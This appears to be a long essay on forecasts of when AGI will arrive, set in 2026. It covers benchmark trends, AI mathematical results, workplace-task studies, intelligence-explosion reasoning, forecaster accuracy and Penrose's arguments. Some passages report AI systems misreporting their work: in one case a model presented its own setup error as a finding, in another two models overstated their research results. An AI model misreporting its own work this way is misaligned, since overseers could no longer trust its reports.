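| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but came third on capability. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress came from later stages of training. The fall in loss in 2026 therefore matters mainly because pretraining is improving again while reinforcement learning continues.

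A similar doubt applies to the speedup that METR found at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

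*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, also found a speedup in AI progress around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts at its code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work under such tight limits.

If a backlog of research and unused chips caused the fall in loss, the fall should slow once OpenAI has worked through them, probably during 2027. Another full year at the present rate would be good evidence for an early arrival of general intelligence, especially if loss also began falling faster at other companies. A return to a fall of 0.022 a year would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because AI improved a great deal at that rate in 2024 and 2025.

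### Famous problems that AI solved in autumn 2026

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by Claude, that resolves the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces.

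Until recently, most forecasters did not expect results like these so soon. The results also weaken the claim that AI only recombines what people already know. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This partly answers Ord's complaint that AI rarely opens up new areas of mathematics, although humans, rather than AI, posed all three problems.

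Pachocki says groundbreaking results began to appear once OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Nobody had predicted that the ability behind them would emerge at that loss. A sceptic who says an ability AI lacks is decades away now has to allow for the chance that it will appear just as suddenly.

But a computer can't check a hiring decision or a plan for a hospital the way it can check a proof. Similar success in fields where people disagree about what counts as a good answer would be much stronger evidence that general intelligence is near.

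### AI fails Epoch's staff standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on work that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, and people judge the results against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

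In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but that no model met the employee standard on any task. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, so the index did not reflect the 17-point difference in the quality of their real work.

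The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that need judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It missed its mistake and reported the failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In November the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

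A model that scores 82% by meeting that share of requirements can still leave most tasks unfinished if each task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements differ in difficulty, and failures tend to occur together. But the calculations show how AI can improve a great deal before it can finish many tasks, and then fairly quickly become able to finish most of them. Epoch has already seen this happen with a simple chart-making task, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. On another task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models had reached a contractor's level by November.

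The management professor Ethan Mollick is more impressed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, describes how he asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keyboard and wrote six playable games on the first try. To find a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

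His standard for AGI is an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. As he says, this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He also looked at the quality of the results, while Epoch asked whether it could use them without a person fixing them first.

If models met Epoch's full standard on half of its tasks by the end of 2027, the remaining gap would look likely to close within a few years. If average scores reached the nineties and stayed there while staff still had to repair nearly every piece of work, the case for a long wait would be much stronger.

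### Thousands of ordinary office tasks

Epoch is one small organisation, and its work is harder than most. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's list of what workers do. The tasks all involve some text, and by GPT-4's estimate, AI could save at least 10% of the time each one takes. People with experience of the job rated answers from 41 language models and judged whether a manager would accept them.

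They considered 60% of the answers usable without editing. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a text component.

That is far more success than Epoch found, probably because the tests are very different. In this study, a model wrote one answer to a self-contained request, and the answer could count as usable even if it was barely good enough. The models Epoch tested had to find their own information and satisfy every item on a list.

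Mertens and colleagues also found that length matters much less than METR's chart suggests. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate dropped by only about 6.6 percentage points. This makes time horizons behave very strangely. Between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025, the best models went from 60% to 70% success on tasks of an hour and a half. On a curve this flat, the newer models could do tasks about 43 times as long with the same success rate as the older ones:

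- In log-odds, the scale that the study uses, going from 60% to 70% is a gain of 0.44.
- Each tenfold increase in length costs 0.27, so the gain pays for 0.44 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 1.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 43.
- A factor of 43 is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months.

The study's estimate of the doubling time for task length is 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. But a worker using these models would only have seen their failure rate fall from four in ten to three in ten. A short doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is about to take over anyone's job.

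Failure rates are easier to interpret. They halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers 88% to 97% of the time. Cutting failures from 30% to 1% takes almost five halvings, which at the same rate would happen between 2036 and 2039. That is later than most forecasters who expect AGI soon predict, but decades before the forty-to-fifty-year estimate.

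Mertens and colleagues call their projection a fast scenario because growth in computing power and new ideas might slow down. But their data end in 2025, before the faster progress of 2026. Repeating the study would help show whether the gains in mathematics and programming have spread to ordinary office work. They would not have spread if failures were still halving every two and a half years. If failures were now halving every year, AI would reach a 1% failure rate by about 2030.

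### How AI could speed up its own development

All these projections assume that people do most of the research. If AI takes over that work, each improvement in AI could speed up the next, and any discoveries still missing could come sooner too. In 1966, I. J. Good described the extreme version, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

Whether the loop gets faster depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company needs twelve months to make its AI twice as capable, and each doubling also doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Any number of doublings would then fit within four years of the start, unless some other limit slowed progress. But if each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the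 third 27, so progress slows down even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic kept some evidence out of the published report, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

Direct tests of AI as a researcher have been much less encouraging. In summer 2026, METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that human work on the contest cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 would buy roughly 4%. Each AI model had up to $10,000 per run, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. GPT-5 and Opus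 4.1 made no real progress.

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

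In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These failures don't contradict METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup at Anthropic, because a team can work much faster with AI doing the programming while people choose the questions and notice when a result is wrong. But an intelligence explosion needs AI to do those things too. If, in a repeat of Epoch's experiment, a new model matched a human method it had never seen, that would be one of the clearest signs that AI was taking over the rest of the research. If several more generations of models failed, the early forecasts would have to move later.

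### What could slow the loop down

The most obvious limit is computing power. AI can produce a hundred times as many ideas as a human team, but a company's chips can run only so many experiments to test them. The extra ideas help only if the AI can tell which ones are worth testing. Two of the main contributors to METR's contest said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so better judgement would save a lot of time, but the models lacked that judgement in Epoch's tests.

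A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that one researcher who used to work at a leading AI company thought $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If so, it would make sense for the company to sell less AI and use more of it for research, at least for as long as it could afford the lost revenue.

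Data could be a problem for skills that a computer can't score. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success, which is easy to get for a program or a proof but hard to get for a research plan that may take a year to show results. AI could perhaps learn to grade such plans, but the models in Epoch's November test rated their own work above better human work, and training on grades like those would reward worse work.

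Physical work limits how fast companies can build chips, power plants and robots. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. But none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they loaded five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

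Some of this may be easier to fix than it looks. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up bottles from five attempts in ten to all ten, and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. An AI coding tool helped write the new software, so faster programming can help robots too, although it won't improve their hands.

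Bottlenecks like these would justify Ege Erdil's doubts about an intelligence explosion before 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027, and Pachocki thinks a flood of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin the same year. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so someone can doubt an early intelligence explosion and still reject the old estimate. For full automation to take until 2066, the obstacles would have to last another 26 years while companies spent enormous sums on removing them.

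Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine from universities. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

The company researchers may know more, because they use models before anyone else. They are also more likely to have joined an AI company because they believed in fast progress, and many will have a financial stake in it. The study can't separate these explanations, because it had 25 volunteers out of 182 people invited, many of them through personal contacts.

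The difference in access will probably grow. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI that is best at research for their own use. The most common reason they gave was competition, since a company that sells such a system also speeds up its rivals. If they are right, a closed loop could run for months before it appeared in any public test, and a lack of progress in public models would be weaker evidence for a late date than it is now.

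## Which forecasters have been right so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. But many AGI forecasters have also predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025 or 2026, and most of those outcomes are now known. If one group had clearly done better than the others, its date for AGI would deserve more weight.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd, who found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, also scored his own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025. Two of the measures are FrontierMath, which tests AI on very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests it on difficult programming problems.

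| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
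| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected more from AI on both tests than most forecasters did, but his predictions were still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, which he predicted would reach six hours by the end of 2026.

In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five when the experts had expected about two for 2026. But experts and superforecasters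 had also underestimated AI on three older tests, so the small set is only part of the explanation.

Todd blames two mistakes for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that steady improvement tends to multiply a low score instead of adding to it. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. Someone who adds five points a year expects 25% three years later, while someone who doubles the score every year expects 80%. (The doubling has to stop as the score gets near 100%.)

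Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, though they underestimated other developments. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in total revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 could be too high.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. What they expected to happen within six months generally took six to 18 months. If the same pattern held for Demis Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029, AGI would arrive between 2028 and about 2035. But the pattern comes from short-term forecasts, and nobody knows whether it applies to AGI.

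### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest miss is in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Its median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the one about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours. The announcement came 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

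Luck is a poor explanation for the early success, because AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. On its own, the success could have been luck. A forecaster whose median is 2054, and who thinks the chance is the same every year, gives a task about a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months. The survey asked about dozens of tasks, so it would not be very strange for one to succeed that early.

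The researchers had also been moving their date in the wrong direction. In the 2023 survey they put such a solution 27 years away, in about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Fourteen months later they put it in about 2054, even though their date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, to 2042. Taken literally, the second survey's dates imply that machines will be able to do every task 12 years before they can produce such a solution.

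The two dates contradict each other, which is a reason to distrust both. The 2042 date may be too late as well, but the contradiction doesn't show how far to move either one.

Other groups did little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. Few people predicted the progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

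### Forecasts that were too fast

People who lead AI companies have made some conspicuous mistakes in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. It graded four of the five as missed:

- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
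- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction in 2016 that AI would soon outperform radiologists

The only successful forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made that bet against Paul Christiano.

One success in five looks much worse than the record that Todd gives company leaders. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are often the most extreme, and five is a tiny sample. Its grades also don't measure how wrong a prediction was, so one that comes true six months late gets the same grade as one that never comes true. Comparing Amodei's mistake with the researchers' 28-year mistake requires knowing when AI reached 90%, which a grade of "missed" doesn't show.

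*AI 2027* is easier to judge because it described events month by month. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote much of the scenario, estimated that reality had moved at about 70% to 90% of its pace. Several parts ran late:

- In the scenario, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made a priority of getting more chips. The authors saw no sign of this.
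- The leading company has protected itself against organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees. The authors don't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that standard.
- AI speeds up AI research more than it had in reality. The authors now think they overestimated this speedup even for the start of the scenario.
- The public pays much more attention to AI. This was the authors' biggest error, although they suspect that they chose a poor poll to measure it.

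Other predictions in the scenario were close or too slow. In the scenario, China's best models were about six months behind the leading American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months. The largest AI company was predicted to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The authors graded their own forecasts and left some older predictions out of the latest comparison. But Todd notes that the scenario showed the course they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario.

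Daniel Kokotajlo used the grading as another way to forecast the Automated Coder, by lengthening the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace of actual progress. If the scenario needs about 20 months from its publication in April 2025, progress at 75% of its pace would take 20 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 months, or until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months, or until early 2028. This method works only if every part of the scenario runs late by the same proportion, but the speedup of AI research had fallen much further behind than most of the other measures, and the later parts of the scenario depend on it.

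In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones. For part of the previous year, he had predicted AGI for the end of 2030. If he is right now, his original scenario was more accurate than his first revision of it.

### Early and late forecasters scored about the same

The best test of whether accurate short-range forecasters favor a particular AGI date comes from a survey by AI Digest. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

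| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
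| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group did well on most of the tests, but its nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored far higher than any earlier model. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Revenue forecasts missed by much more. The starting figure was out of date, but many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of these ranges contained it.

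Epoch AI then compared the people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. As a group, the people with early dates had no advantage. Their average score on the five tests was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the late group, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time. Some people with early dates did very well, including three from the AI Futures Project. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

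Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly about how much the tests show about the distance to AGI. Both could correctly predict a 90% score, with Lifland counting it as a big step toward AGI and Erdil as a small one.

However, the survey hardly tested the forty-to-fifty-year estimate. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "late" group were thinking of the 2030s. A comparison with LEAP, whose experts have a median of 2050 for AGI, covers a wider range of timelines. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most LEAP members' forecasts. More than six months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest group had predicted 40% by the end of 2025.

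On this test, a group that mostly expected AGI very soon beat a group that mostly expected it later. But many of the AI Digest respondents read a newsletter about AI, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field. Knowing the latest results probably helped them more than expecting AGI around 2030 did, since expecting it early made no measurable difference to accuracy within this group.

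### The older record

People have been predicting human-level AI since the field began, and two of its founders were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

Promises like these later hurt the field. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recalls that researchers had a bad reputation for overpromising during the "AI winters", and that academics became much more cautious about the future as a result. That caution may have contributed to recent forecasts of slow progress.

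Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed decades of AI predictions and found that people tended to predict AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. A date that far off is near enough to be interesting, but distant enough that few people will check whether the prediction came true. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of two current estimates, the researchers' 2042 and the LEAP experts' 2050, which were 18 and 24 years away when they were given. The old forty-to-fifty-year estimate is well outside this range, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

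Hinton made a more specific forecast about radiologists in 2016, when he said that people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed because AI did not displace them. Displacement is the right test of his advice about training but a weaker test of his claim about AI's ability, since hospitals may keep employing radiologists for their other work even if software reads scans better.

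Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened by 2023 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Progress had been slower than expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the overall result doesn't show that the forecasts underestimated progress in language.

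Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an older forecasting tournament on Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. More recently, though, forecasters have underestimated at least one economic indicator, AI companies' revenue. A group's past bias is therefore a poor guide to its future bias, and moving everyone's AGI date earlier to correct for 2025 forecasts that underestimated progress could be a mistake.

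### How much a good record is worth

A correct forecast should raise confidence in someone's wider view only if people with rival views thought the outcome less likely. Suppose a reader gives equal credit to one forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and another who expects it in 2065. If the first gave AI a 40% chance of passing a test, the second gave it 10%, and it passes, the first now deserves four times as much credit as the second, or 80% of the total. If both had given it 40%, the split stays at 50:50, however impressive the result.

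The progress in mathematics therefore counts heavily against people who expected AGI to arrive late because they thought AI would need decades to solve hard open problems. It counts much less against Rodney Brooks, whose argument is about undiscovered methods and physical abilities, and it does little to settle the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so even a very high score would not show that AI can do that research alone.

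Measures of AI's usefulness should separate the two sides better. Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predicted. Revenue is evidence against his claim about usefulness, because it grew faster than almost anyone expected and faster than *AI 2027* predicted. But companies can earn a great deal from a few uses, such as programming, while AGI has to be good at nearly everything.

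The forecasters with the best general records have also proved themselves only over short periods. In a 2015 study, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The year 2050 is nearly thirty times further away than 300 days. AI systems now match superforecasters on standard questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers do not yet know how well this skill carries over to less traditional ones.

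The superforecasters' predictions show that forecasts of short-term progress and forecasts of AGI's arrival are only loosely connected. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did, yet in spring 2026 their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050. Someone who trusted the experts more because of their better short-term record would therefore choose the later date.

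## The argument that minds depend on quantum effects

Almost all these forecasters assume that a computer could in principle do whatever a mind does. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, and that the explanation lies in physics nobody has discovered yet. If he is right, AI on ordinary chips will never match people at everything.

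### The Gödel argument

Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could use them to produce proofs. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Penrose claims that a mathematician can still see that the statement is true.

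*Shadows of the Mind* uses a version of the theorem about programs that never stop, which goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever. Suppose that A is a sound procedure for recognising such programs. This means that A, given a program and an input, stops only if the program would run for ever on that input.

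1. Number all the programs that take a single whole number as input. Use A to examine each program running on its own number, such as program 5 running on the input 5.
2. Used in this way, A needs only one number as input, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program *k*.
3. Now use A to examine program *k* running on the input *k*. Program *k* running on *k* is this very examination, so if A stops, program *k* stops too. But A stops only when the program it examines runs for ever. Since A makes no mistakes, it cannot stop.
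4. Program *k* therefore runs for ever on the input *k*. We have just worked this out, but A can never tell us.

The same steps work for any sound procedure. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) writes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He recalls that he leaned towards thinking the mind was a computer until he learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student in 1952 or 1953.

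### Can people know that their own reasoning is sound?

The usual objection is that the argument proves only that program *k* runs for ever *if* A is sound, and a computer can prove that too. To drop the "if", a mathematician has to know that A is sound, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that if A stands for all of the mathematician's own reasoning. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a similar argument before Penrose, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that it fails if we cannot establish that human minds are consistent.

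Scott Aaronson, who debated Penrose in 2016, doubts that people can simply see which systems of axioms are consistent. In *Can computers become conscious?*, he says he would bet his left leg that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, thinks the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent, and has no idea whether set theory is consistent with one of the more extreme extra axioms added. He gets these answers by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from guessing in the same way.

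Penrose replies that mathematicians do make mistakes but can correct them, because they compare their work with an ideal standard of proof, and his argument is about that ideal. He also says that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in the ideal case, most of science would collapse with it.

Penrose also thinks it implausible that mathematicians unknowingly follow an algorithm too complicated to understand. Such an algorithm would have to handle very abstract questions about infinite sets, an ability that would not have helped our ancestors survive. Natural selection could more easily have favoured a general ability to understand. If engineers built such an algorithm, they would know how they had trained it, even if the result was unimaginably complicated. He argues that they could then construct the matching formal system and apply Gödel's theorem to it.

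The point about evolution is a good reason to think that mathematical ability comes from a more general ability, but it does not show that this ability is beyond computation. A program that learns could also acquire abilities that nobody selected it for. The point about ideals has a similar gap, because a fallible program can also correct its mistakes. Penrose's conclusion is therefore still consistent with the mind being a computer whose reasoning is slightly unsound, or sound in a way that nobody can verify. He accepts that both are logically possible but finds neither plausible.

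*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds much more interesting. Suppose a formal system F contains every method of proof open to people. A mathematician can then reason as follows. "If I am F, then F is sound, and it stays sound if I add the statement that I am F. The enlarged system therefore has a true Gödel statement that it cannot prove. But I have just seen that the statement is true, using only the assumption that I am F. So I can do something the enlarged system can't, and I am not F."

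Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from supposing we can know we are sound, and that it arises whether or not minds are computers. Penrose thinks he can avoid it by considering only statements that a given program never stops running.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that this argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Such notions easily produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false", so logicians handle them carefully. Koellner built a system that allows them and showed that it proves Gödel's weaker conclusion that either no machine can match the human mind or some mathematical questions can never be settled. According to Koellner, Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact". Getting from there to Penrose's view would require showing that people could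 in principle settle every mathematical question, which nobody has done.

Most scholars reject the Gödel argument. Even the physicist Henry Stapp, who favours a quantum account of the mind himself, identified a gap in the reasoning in Stapp (1994), in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*

### A collapse that no computer could calculate

If human thought is beyond computation, some process in the brain must be too. The known laws of physics don't obviously allow for such a process, since a computer can apparently simulate them to any desired precision. Penrose therefore looked for a place where those laws are incomplete, and chose quantum measurement.

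Left alone, a quantum system's amplitudes change smoothly and predictably, but measurement replaces them with a single random result, which physicists call collapse. They disagree about why measurement should be special. Penrose thinks collapse is a physical event caused by gravity. An object in two places at once would bend space and time in two different ways, and he proposes that this combination is unstable. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give its average lifetime as

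τ ≈ ħ ÷ E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The heavier the object, the sooner it collapses. A single isolated electron might last for thousands of years, but a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

In standard quantum theory, which possibility survives is purely random. Penrose suggests that the outcome may instead follow a rule that no computer could calculate. He calls his reasons for expecting this "far from conclusive", and the theory that would contain the rule does not exist yet.

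Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, supplied the biology. He read *The Emperor's New Mind* and thought that microtubules "fit the bill perfectly", as he recalls in *Orch OR*. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres across, built from a protein called tubulin. They hold cells in shape and act as tracks for moving material inside them. In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, each tubulin can be in a combination of two states, like a qubit, and huge numbers of them act together across many neurons. When the combination collapses, it produces a moment of consciousness and influences which neurons fire. This might happen about 40 times a second.

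The tubulins have to stay isolated from their surroundings until gravity collapses their quantum state. If nearby molecules cause the collapse first, they add randomness that hides any uncomputable choice, and the result looks just like what ordinary quantum theory predicts.

### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

Penrose's argument rules out quantum computers as well as classical ones, although people often cite his work as a reason to think that AGI will need quantum computers. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes Penrose and others as arguing that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain.

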